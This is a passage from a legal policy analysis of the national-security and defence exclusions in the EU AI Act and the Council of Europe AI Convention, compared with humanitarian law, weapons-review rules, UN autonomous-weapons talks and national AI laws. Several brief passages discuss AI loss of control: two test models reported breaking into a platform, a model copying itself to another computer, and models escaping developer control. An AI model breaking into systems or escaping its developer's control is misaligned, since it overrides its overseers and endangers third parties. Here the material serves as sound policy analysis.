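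The instruction is only in a recital, and the Council could change its mind. But the Commission is unlikely to ignore it, because the same decision requires the Council to be involved in every position the EU takes in the Conference. A change is more likely to come from the dispute over votes. If the EU failed to get its 27 votes and the member states joined the Convention alongside it, they could discuss national security as parties in their own right.

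The Council did not extend this arrangement to later treaties. Under Recital 8 of the decision, the EU should assess afresh, for any future international agreement on AI, which powers belong to it and which to its member states. If states negotiated a limit on frontier AI risk, the member states could therefore take part directly and agree to rules on their own defence and intelligence work, which the Commission could not do for them.

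## What do critics object to, and what do defenders reply?

Most of the published criticism of the exclusions comes from one coalition of campaign groups and academics. In March 2022, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, published and endorsed an article in which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) proposed changes to the AI Act's exclusion (EDRi, 2022). By early 2024, more than 90 organisations were asking negotiators to bring security authorities under the Convention, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI*. The academic critics Plixavra Vogiatzoglou and Douwe Korff also signed the coalition's open letter, so the critics' agreement is weaker evidence than it may look.

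Defenders have written much less than critics. Governments gave their reasons in recitals and negotiating papers, and occasionally in interviews. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who chaired the Convention's negotiations, told the Italian news agency ANSA in February 2024 that such exemptions are "sensitive but sometimes necessary - even in democratic societies". ANSA described him as non-committal on whether the treaty should contain one. A fair account of the defence therefore has to fill in some of the reasoning.

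### Would a restriction clause have been enough?

Critics see no need for an exclusion because human rights treaties already handle national security through restriction clauses. The Conference of International NGOs at the Council of Europe (CINGO) made this argument in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, citing the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. National courts have some latitude in weighing security against rights, but the European Court of Human Rights has never accepted this latitude as a blanket exception.

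CINGO offered negotiators two ways to handle national security in the AI Convention. They could leave it out of the text, so that national courts would weigh it under the human rights treaties their country had joined. Or they could mention it only as a ground for limiting particular rights, subject to the usual tests.

Defenders can reply that an exclusion does no harm, because human rights law still applies to whatever the Convention leaves out. CINGO answered that the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States, Canada, Japan or Israel, or any other country outside Europe that might join later. That is correct, but the gap is narrower than it sounds, because all four have ratified the UN covenant, which CINGO also cites. However, no international court enforces the covenant, and neither human rights treaty contains duties written for AI.

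Defenders have a stronger argument when they say the two organisations lacked the power to do what critics wanted. This is a serious point about the Council of Europe and armed forces, because the Council's Statute excludes national defence from its work. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin, two lawyers at the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, dispute how far that exclusion reaches. They say it covers matters such as military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations. The Statute also gives the Council authority over human rights, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if that convention did not apply to war. On this reading, the AI Convention could have covered an army's use of AI to rank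 recruits, but probably not its use of AI to pick targets.

The argument about powers is much weaker for intelligence services, because the Statute does not exclude national security and the Court of Justice has held that EU law still applies to some of the private companies that help these services. The obstacle to a broader treaty in 2023 was the EU's negotiating mandate, which the member states had written themselves.

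Some critics want more than a restriction clause. Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, examined both instruments in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (2022). *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* reports that he has called for national security agencies to come under EU law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That would probably require member states to amend the EU treaties, so his argument is about what the law should be and is not evidence that lawmakers had this option in 2024.

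The critics have the better case on national security. A restriction clause would have let an intelligence service keep its secrets while requiring its government to explain why the service could not, for example, test a system before using it. The clause would also have placed only a modest burden on governments. Babická and Giacomin acknowledge that the European Court of Human Rights has been inconsistent in security cases and has sometimes given states wide latitude. That inconsistency also means the clause would have protected people less than the campaigners imply in their letters.

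### Have governments used national security as a label?

Neither text defines national security, and European countries have no common concept of it, as the academic article *Legal regulation on the use of artificial intelligence* notes. Critics expect governments to exploit this by describing police work, border control or the monitoring of protests as national security.

Defenders can point out that the Court of Justice has defined "national security" and, as Vogiatzoglou notes on Verfassungsblog, reads security exceptions to EU law strictly. One judgment cited there, from April 2020, concerned Poland and Hungary's refusal to take part in a temporary scheme to share out asylum seekers among member states. The Court held that the two countries could not ignore the scheme by invoking law and order and internal security in general terms. But the scheme had expired in 2017, so the ruling came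 too late for the asylum seekers it was meant to help.

The best-documented cases involve Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. In Spain, the head of the intelligence service told a parliamentary committee in May 2022 that the service had monitored 18 people linked to the Catalan independence movement, each time with a judge's approval. In Hungary, where the targets included journalists, the data protection authority concluded in January 2022 that the surveillance was lawful, accepting national security as the reason. After an inquiry, the European Parliament demanded reforms in 2023. Vogiatzoglou regards the affair as a bad precedent, in which governments invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight.

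The Hungarian case is stronger evidence for the critics than the Spanish one. In Spain, a judge had approved each operation, and a movement that had tried to break up the state arguably threatened its constitutional structure, which is close to the centre of the Court's definition. It is much harder to see how a reporter could seriously destabilise Hungary. The Hungarian case shows that a government can apply the national-security label to journalism and that a national regulator may accept it. However, both cases concern ordinary hacking tools, so they provide no direct evidence about the AI Act.

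Another case from Hungary involves the AI Act more directly. In 2025 the government banned Pride events and turned to facial recognition to identify attendees. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that this may have breached the Act's ban on real-time identification in public places. It also reports that ECNL, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the European Commission to take Hungary to court. When the article appeared, Hungary had not invoked national security.

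This partly undercuts the critics, because a government willing to use face recognition on a Pride march apparently didn't think it needed the exclusion. Its case for using the exclusion would also have been weak, since under the Commission's guidelines police work against offences always falls within the Act. But Article 2(3) does not require a government to declare in advance that it is relying on the exclusion, so Hungary could still have raised it for the first time in court.

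Tech Policy Press also mentions that France set up a national institute for evaluating AI and explicitly linked it to national security. This is weak evidence of relabelling, because an institute that tests AI models has a plausible security role, and its remit does not exempt the companies whose models it tests.

Critics have the most reason to worry about migration, but they also have the least evidence there. Vogiatzoglou writes that some member states might be eager to stretch national security to border management. In the asylum judgment, two governments made a similar argument about a different exception. None of these cases involved Article 2(3) itself. The AI Act's first bans took effect only in February 2025, and the Convention has no cases because it is not in force.

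Even so, the critics are right that governments may stretch the term "national security". Governments have done so before, and courts corrected them late or not at all. The objection is stronger for the Convention, because parties outside the EU do not have to follow the Court of Justice's definition. Lawmakers could easily have reduced the danger by requiring a government to record its reasons for relying on the exclusion and show them to an independent body with security clearance.

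### Companies that sell to security bodies

A company that sells face-recognition software only to intelligence services profits like any other software firm but has none of the AI Act's duties. Critics find this hard to justify because private firms build most of the excluded systems. ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators*, which a coalition sent before the last round of talks, called for rules that cover the public and private sectors equally.

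Defenders reply that the exclusion should depend on the purpose of the work, whoever does it. If an intelligence service may run a system without the Act's duties, it would be odd to impose them on a contractor running the same system for the service. Doing so would give governments a reason to keep the work in house, where they often have less expertise. Defenders also worry about secrecy, because the Act requires a provider to document how its system works, and that documentation would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

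Secrecy is a reason to keep the documents from outsiders, but not to excuse the company from writing them. The AI Act already makes this distinction for law enforcement and border control, where providers of high-risk systems will have to register them in a section of the EU database that is closed to the public. In exceptional cases of public security, an authority can also let a system go into use before its provider has completed the normal checks. Vogiatzoglou lists both rules among the Act's many concessions to law enforcement. Lawmakers could have extended both to suppliers of intelligence services, perhaps with a national security inspector in place of the usual regulator.

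How much the exclusion matters for suppliers depends on where a technology starts. Babická and Giacomin warn that technology often begins in the military and later finds a civilian use, sometimes unexpectedly. Its makers would then have designed it without the safeguards in either text. Vogiatzoglou cites the opposite pattern for AI, in which armed forces adopt useful systems that commercial companies have already developed. This second pattern is now more common for general software such as language models, where the exclusion makes little difference because the supplier already has civilian duties. The first pattern is more likely for drones and for software that analyses intercepted signals.

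Vogiatzoglou also objects that the exclusion splits the market into products that comply with the Act and products that do not. EU research programmes complicate this, because the civil-security systems they fund must comply with EU law even if an intelligence service later wants them.

Critics have the stronger argument about companies that sell a product, because the product can be tested and documented without revealing any operation. Defenders have the stronger argument when a contractor operates a system under an intelligence service's instructions, because the contractor is doing what the service's own staff would otherwise do. The underlying dispute is then whether the service itself should have duties.

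### Do the gravest uses get the least scrutiny?

An employer that uses AI to sort job applications will have to keep a person in charge of the system, but an intelligence service that uses AI to decide whom to watch will not. Hoxtell concludes that the Convention's exclusion of national security leaves out some of the most rights-sensitive uses of AI and makes them harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

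Critics are especially concerned about systems that the AI Act bans. In EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), ECNL warned that governments could have such systems "resuscitated" for national security. For example, the Act bans AI that predicts, solely from a personality profile, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban would not apply if an intelligence service used a similar program to predict who will join a terrorist group. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for an end to blanket exclusions and for risk and impact assessments before and during use.

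Defenders mainly cite military need. An army under attack may have to change its air-defence software within days, but the Act would require a new assessment after any substantial change to a high-risk system. Human oversight is sensible in a bank but can be fatal when a missile will arrive in seconds. Governments also argue that international law is the better framework for the use of force.

Deleting the exclusion would have done little to regulate weapons, so critics who want rules for AI in combat would have needed a different law. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, policing and border control, but does not mention targeting. Many of the duties would therefore have applied to an army's personnel office, and few or none to most targeting software.

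The Convention is less specific, so it could have covered more. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* repeats the most pointed example, from Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group: the exclusion for national security means that the treaty would not affect how Israel uses AI to select and attack targets in Gaza. Reiners is right about the result, but targeting by an army falls under the separate exclusion for national defence, which a government cannot waive. A restriction clause for intelligence services would therefore have changed nothing in Gaza. Israel has also signed the treaty without ratifying it.

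Removing the exclusions would not have guaranteed much scrutiny. *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes a "silicon curtain of secrecy" around police and migration systems, which the AI Act does cover. Statewatch found that police officials from the member states had worked through a little-known body, the European Clearing Board, to weaken the Act's safeguards. This evidence concerns policing and does not show who obtained the military and national security exclusion, but it suggests that governments would have negotiated similar concessions for intelligence services if the Act had covered them.

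Critics have the stronger argument on surveillance. The impact assessments ECNL requested would not have stopped any operation, and the sensitivity of the work is not a good enough reason for a government to refuse even a secret assessment. Defenders have a stronger case on combat, because neither instrument contains rules that an army could usefully apply to targeting.

### Do the exclusions weaken the two texts as global models?

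The Council of Europe promotes its treaty as a global standard, and critics say the exclusion sets a bad example for other countries. In *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, highlighted the warning that national-security exemptions could help authoritarian governments. Such a government could join the treaty and take credit for protecting human rights while exempting its secret police's use of AI.

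The treaty has some protection against this. Babická and Giacomin explain that a country that did not help draft it can join only if all the parties agree to invite it. Any party could therefore keep out a government with an abusive secret police. But this safeguard does not cover countries that took part in the talks, or members that turn authoritarian after joining.

Some critics of the treaty focus on problems other than the exclusion. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warned just before the final talks that the draft could be a "missed opportunity". It objected to the vague wording, the possible exclusion of private companies and the lack of banned uses, but did not mention national security. Global Partners Digital's *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) lists the exclusion as one of four main shortcomings,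 yet describes the group as "cautiously optimistic", partly because negotiators avoided an even broader exemption. ECNL was more pessimistic, and EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024) puts the exclusion first among the treaty's flaws.

Defenders' practical answer to all five objections is that there might have been no agreement without the exclusions. This is quite persuasive for the AI Act. A group of at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. The nine governments, led by France, that Investigate Europe identified as defending the exclusion in ambassadors' meetings represent about 43%. They might not have voted down the whole Act over the exclusion, and they did give way on the word "exclusively". But Parliament had good reason to think that they would not give up the exclusion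 altogether.

Hoxtell, whose study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin draws on seven interviews, finds that the exclusion made the Convention acceptable to more signatories but less effective. Many EU governments, including Germany and France, preferred a text that many countries would join to a more ambitious one that few would. One interviewee recalled that the Council of Europe's earlier treaty on cybercrime had prompted a weaker rival at the United Nations, which suggests that stricter rules do not automatically become the global model.

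But in Hoxtell's account, the only clear refusal on national security came from the EU side. The United States wanted the subject covered, and its condition for signing concerned private companies. Other governments may have privately threatened to leave, but this is difficult to check. Vladislava Stoyanova of Lund University, who studied the drafting of the Council of Europe treaty, asked its secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025 and learned that states' positions are not public.

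Signatures and ratifications give the claim limited support. Six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks are not listed as signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Four Council of Europe members outside the EU, including Türkiye, are not listed either. The exclusions were evidently not enough to persuade these states to sign. Only the EU has ratified the convention, and a government participant in the talks told Hoxtell that American ratification was highly unlikely under the Trump administration.

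This does not prove that a treaty without the exclusions would have done as well. States delay ratification for many reasons, and a stricter text could have attracted fewer signatures. Israel and Ukraine, both at war when the treaty opened for signature, would probably have hesitated to sign one that covered their armed forces. Security probably did not decide the matter for small signatories such as Andorra and San Marino. The claim that the exclusions were needed to win signatures is therefore sound for the EU, which would have been very hard to bring in without an exclusion for national security, but it is a guess for most other signatories.

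## Does other law cover what the exclusions leave out?

Defenders of the exclusions point out that armed forces and intelligence services must still obey other law when the AI Act and the Convention exclude them. That law covers attacks and surveillance in some detail, but it has very few rules on how a state should train a powerful model, test it before relying on it or protect it from theft. A frontier risk limit would mostly concern training, testing and security.

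### Humanitarian law and weapons reviews

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is found mainly in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. It applies whatever technology an army uses. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If a program labels an apartment block as a barracks, the commander who orders the strike is still responsible for checking what could be checked. Military and national courts enforce these rules, and the International Criminal Court can try some war crimes, but usually only after people have died.

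Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This review is the nearest thing in existing treaty law to a safety check on military AI, because it applies in peacetime and starts during development.

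The review is about a legal question, though. A lawyer who reviews an AI-guided missile has good reason to ask for tests of how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but no particular reason to ask whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the software from the laboratory's network, or what might go wrong during training. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result, and no outside body checks that a review took place. The United States never ratified the protocol, although its Defense Department reviews weapons under its own policy.

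It is also unclear which AI models Article 36 covers. Software that steers a missile is part of a weapon, and a language model that drafts orders for spare parts is not. A model that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve falls between the two, and governments have not agreed on whether Article 36 covers it.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed new rules for such systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty is meant to bind armed forces, so a military exclusion would defeat its purpose. But its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

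The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the report's definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have met that requirement, because the battery can fire without it.

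Sari argues that under the new wording, sensors and analytical software might count as parts of a weapon simply because they can feed into its targeting. A state might then have to review them under Article 36. Governments may not have intended this, since the group's chair told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

If Sari is right, a general-purpose model could come under weapons review once an army connects it to an autonomous weapon. A far more capable model that plans a whole campaign but leaves every shot to a soldier would still fall outside the definition, while some very simple software could fall inside it. *Benchmark I*, a report by Afina and Mannsperger for the UN's disarmament research institute, says the Goalkeeper gun on Dutch warships operates largely autonomously but uses an optimisation algorithm and no AI. The gun could well qualify, since it can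 fire at crewed aircraft as well as missiles. The definition sorts systems by whether they can kill without a human operator, rather than by capability as a frontier risk limit would.

The experts' drafts nevertheless contain some duties that resemble AI safety rules. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, called on states to make sure that:

- someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can disable itself;
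- the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
- commanders limit where it operates, for how long and how many times it can attack;
- lawyers review any modification that significantly affects how it selects and engages targets.

A July 2026 draft went further on testing. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) praised the draft's requirements to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions and to make their targeting functions adequately predictable. The ICRC also wanted the draft to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

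These are real safeguards against a weapon that runs out of control on a battlefield. But the December draft does not mention general-purpose models or software theft, and the only investigations it requires are internal. The final report may also be weaker than either draft. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

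The report is not binding. The experts' mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped to change this at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the experts' report a sufficient basis for negotiations. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted a large majority of CCW members as supporters of such a treaty.

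*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the final night of the conference, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

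News reports treated this as a failure. Foulkes (2026), in *Killer robots*, wrote that the talks had not delivered binding rules, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said the effort had "run aground". Løvold's headline goes slightly further than the decision, because states have agreed to write something but have not decided whether it will be binding. A binding protocol still looks unlikely. In September Russia told the other members that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The majority could write a treaty outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

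### Intelligence services before the European Court of Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights is the main international check on European intelligence services. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights applied it to British surveillance, for example, in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, decided on 25 May 2021. Campaign groups and journalists brought the case after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed in 2013 that British services were intercepting communications in bulk from the cables that carry internet traffic.

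The Court accepted that a state may do this to protect its national security if safeguards apply throughout. The service has to assess at each stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government has to authorise the operation at the outset, and independent bodies must supervise it and be able to review it afterwards. British law fell short because a minister approved the warrants, warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval. The Court found violations of the rights to privacy and freedom of expression.

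Those safeguards still apply when a service uses AI. If the service replaced its search terms with a model that picks out suspicious messages by itself, it would still need independent authorisation. The authorising body would want to know what the model looks for, and the service might not be able to explain this. The Court designed its test for search terms that people can list and approve in advance, and did not explain how the test would work for a model that has learned its own patterns.

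The judgment also shows how slow this kind of enforcement is. The first applicants complained to the Court in 2013 and won almost eight years later, after Parliament had replaced the law. The Court can find a violation and award compensation, but it has no inspectors, and the Council of Europe's governments supervise how the state responds. The Court also has no jurisdiction over the United States or China, where companies train most of the leading models. Defenders are right that European intelligence services face serious legal limits when they use AI against people, but those limits protect the people under surveillance, and a powerful model can endanger many others.

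### A UN resolution, political declarations and a condition on EU money

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general, on 24 December 2024. Afina and Mannsperger explain that it is considered a landmark because it goes beyond autonomous weapons to command, intelligence, logistics, training and cyber operations. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views, which appeared in June 2025. The resolution keeps military AI on the UN's agenda while the organisation's newer AI bodies deal only with civilian uses. But such resolutions are recommendations, and this one contains no guidance on how a laboratory should test or protect a model.

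The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more practical. The states that endorse it agree that they should test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI throughout its life, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Dutch and South Korean governments started a separate series of summits, which produced a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024. The Blueprint adds that states need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Both texts come closer to addressing frontier risk than humanitarian law does. Neither is binding, nobody verifies compliance with them, and China has endorsed neither.

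Some defence ministries have also written rules for themselves. According to Afina and Mannsperger, Singapore wants its military AI to be responsible, reliable, robust and safe throughout development and deployment. The defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed in February 2025 to exchange information and good practice. Rules like Singapore's can cover training and testing, but the ministry that wrote them also decides whether it has followed them.

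The EU has one binding rule that applies directly to military AI, a limit on what the European Defence Fund can pay for. The Fund finances joint research and development by European arms companies, and began with a budget of roughly €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Under Article 10(6) of its founding regulation, it cannot support the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage human targets. The European Commission enforces this by rejecting applications for such projects. The Fund may still pay for early-warning systems and for defences against such weapons.

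This is only a condition on a subsidy, since a member state can build the same weapon with its own money. But it weakens one argument for the AI Act's exclusion, because EU lawmakers evidently had the power to attach a rule about AI to defence projects when they based it on industrial and research policy. They could presumably require security measures or safety tests in the same way for any military model the EU helps fund, but they have not done so.

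### What reaches the risks behind a frontier limit

A frontier risk limit would address four main dangers: people losing control of a highly capable system, an accident during development, the theft of a model, and large-scale cyber or biological misuse. The table compares these dangers with the rules described above.

| Rules | Loss of control | Accident in development | Theft of a model | Cyber or biological misuse |
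|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | Forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit | No rule | No rule | Forbids indiscriminate attacks in armed conflict |
| Article 36 reviews | Relevant only if it could make a weapon unlawful to use | No rule on safety in the laboratory | No rule | Cover a state's own cyber weapons |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Possible duty to protect life, untested for AI | Possible duty to protect life, untested for AI | Possible duty to protect life, untested for AI | Possible duty to protect life, untested for AI |
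| UN drafts on autonomous weapons (not binding) | Human control and deactivation, for weapons only | Testing of weapons, but no rule on safety in the laboratory | No rule | No specific rule |
| Resolution 79/239 (not binding) | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Political declarations (not binding) | Ability to switch systems off | Testing throughout a system's life | General commitment to test security | Seoul text opposes AI's contributing to weapons of mass destruction |
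| European Defence Fund condition | No money for weapons that attack people without human control | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Accidents in development show the gap most clearly. If the two OpenAI models that broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test had belonged to a defence laboratory, humanitarian law would not have applied to the test, because there was no armed conflict. If the laboratory had meant the models to become cyber weapons, its lawyers might have reviewed them under Article 36, but only to decide whether an army could lawfully use them. The UN definition of autonomous weapons would probably not have covered software that attacks computers and kills nobody. The American declaration supports testing and an off switch, but the platform could not have sued anyone for ignoring it.

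Human rights law offers a better argument than the surveillance cases suggest. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities knew that methane could explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and did not do enough about it. The explosion killed 39 people. The Court required states to regulate dangerous activities, public or private, including how operators secure and supervise them. A lawyer could reasonably argue that this duty extends to a state laboratory whose model could kill many people. But the Court would most likely hear the case after a disaster, and it has no technical standard for judging the laboratory's precautions.

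The rules on loss of control mostly assume a weapon that someone has sent to a certain place for a certain time, so the UN drafts concentrate on perimeters, numbers of attacks and deactivation. With a frontier model, loss of control could start on the developer's own servers, before anyone has given the model a weapon or a mission. An army could comply with all the battlefield limits and still have no plan for a model that copies itself to another computer.

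National law, however, probably does cover the theft of a model. Governments vet the people who handle classified information and can imprison those who leak it, so a military laboratory may well guard a model better than a company would. These laws protect a state's secrets, and each government decides how strictly to apply them. If someone stole a dangerous model, none of the rules in the table would clearly require the government to warn other countries at risk.

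Long-standing rules forbid the worst forms of misuse by governments' own forces. Humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks, including the release of a self-spreading cyber weapon whose effects nobody could contain, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons for armies as well as everyone else. Neither requires the developer of a model to find out beforehand whether it would help an outsider carry out such an attack. A company that sells a frontier model in the EU must assess that risk under Article 55 of the AI Act, but a defence laboratory that keeps an equally capable model to itself has no comparable duty under any of the binding rules in the table.

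## Do other AI laws and international processes draw the same line?

Binding AI laws outside the EU usually exclude defence, and often national security too. The UN's general texts on AI exclude military uses. Most declarations from AI safety summits do not mention armed forces, which is harder to interpret. Few texts expressly cover the military unless they are only about military AI. California's frontier AI law comes close, because a company keeps most of its duties under the law when it works for the Pentagon.

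The AI Act and the Convention alone cannot show how common such exclusions are, because they are not fully independent examples. EU governments pressed for the Convention's scope to match the AI Act's.

### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It covers the EU and nineteen countries and territories, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. The researchers call these places AI middle powers because no company based there has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a limit that excludes the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official sources for rules on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 101 relevant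 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and also recorded where a thorough search found nothing.

The study does not count exclusions, because the researchers left out every instrument on defence or national security. They reasoned that any count would be incomplete, since AI laws often exclude these subjects and governments often regulate them in unpublished documents. They say that exclusions comparable to the AI Act's "recur across the sample", but not how many they found or where. They chose the jurisdictions for variety and for the languages they could read, and warn against generalising from them. The sample includes France and Germany as well as the EU, whose Act binds both.

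In the same study, only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require AI providers to assess systemic risks, and both exclude defence and national security. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have proposed similar duties but not enacted them, and most of the other jurisdictions rely on guidance and strategies. Only 22% of the provisions in the study are binding. A government has little reason to exempt its army from non-binding guidance, so the number of laws that can show whether other jurisdictions draw the same line is much smaller than twenty.

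### National laws outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US guide for exporters. Article 4(2) exempts AI developed or used solely for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree, according to a summary by NYCU, a Taiwanese university. "Solely" has the same effect as "exclusively" in the EU AI Act, so the Korean Act should still cover a product made for both police and intelligence agencies. It also covers ordinary police work, and its "high-impact" uses include analysing faces and fingerprints for criminal investigations, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

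The Korean exclusion differs from the European one in two ways. First, the South Korean government must specify in a public decree which tasks count as defence or national security, whereas the EU AI Act requires no such list. Second, the Korean exclusion covers "AI" in general, which the Korean law defines broadly enough to include models. A model that a company trains only for a defence ministry is therefore almost certainly exempt in South Korea, even if training takes more than 10^26 operations, the level at which the law's safety duties begin. It is uncertain whether such a model is exempt in the EU.

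South Korea is not a fully independent example, however. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sets out the exclusion, includes a note that the EU AI Act has one too. In a report by APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, South Korean campaigners listed the exclusion among the law's most disputed features. In January 2026, 33 legislators from the two largest parties proposed a separate law on defence AI because the exclusion had left no legal basis for regulating its development and safety, as MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026) reported. The national AI plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), makes AI-based military strength one of twelve strategic priorities.

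Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house in March 2025, according to the Senado Federal. The Senate's version exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. It has no exemption for national security, so Brazil's intelligence service would apparently have to comply, although deputies can still change the text. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 exempts work done solely for defence, security or cryptography, which suggests that the exclusion appeals to one-party states as well as democracies.

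A Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025 would have exempted any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies. The exemption depended on who was in charge rather than what the system was used for, so an army using software for flood relief would have been exempt, whereas it can come under the AI Act. Canadian ministers did not copy the EU's wording, so they evidently had their own reasons for an exclusion.

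The United States has no general AI law, but the White House sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Those rules, most recently rewritten in April 2025, do not cover AI that forms part of a "national security system". Federal law uses this term for systems involved in intelligence, military command or weapons, and for others critical to military or intelligence missions. It does not include routine administrative software, such as payroll and personnel systems, so the exclusion does not cover everything the armed forces do. The rules can apply to a program that the US Army uses to rank job applicants, for example, whereas a similar military program in the EU may well fall within the AI Act's exclusion.

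### California's law on frontier AI

The laws above mostly regulate uses of AI. California's *SB 53* (2025) is a better test for a frontier risk limit because it applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and concerns catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a company's work on a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

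Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it, though the law does not cap the risk a company may take. The plan must cover protecting unreleased models from theft and managing the risks of using models inside the company. These companies must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. Every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

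The California law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators added this exclusion by amendment, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They gave up little regulatory power, because the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating the federal government. The exclusion is much narrower than the AI Act's, because it removes one source of risk from the definition but does not exempt the model or the company that built it.

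Suppose a large Californian company trains a frontier model only for the Pentagon. The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, even though no civilian can buy the model. Its safety plan has to cover the danger that a thief copies the model or that the model escapes the company's control during testing. If the Air Force later uses the model in a lawful operation, deaths in that operation do not count as a catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether they would count if the company's own engineers ran the model for the Air Force.

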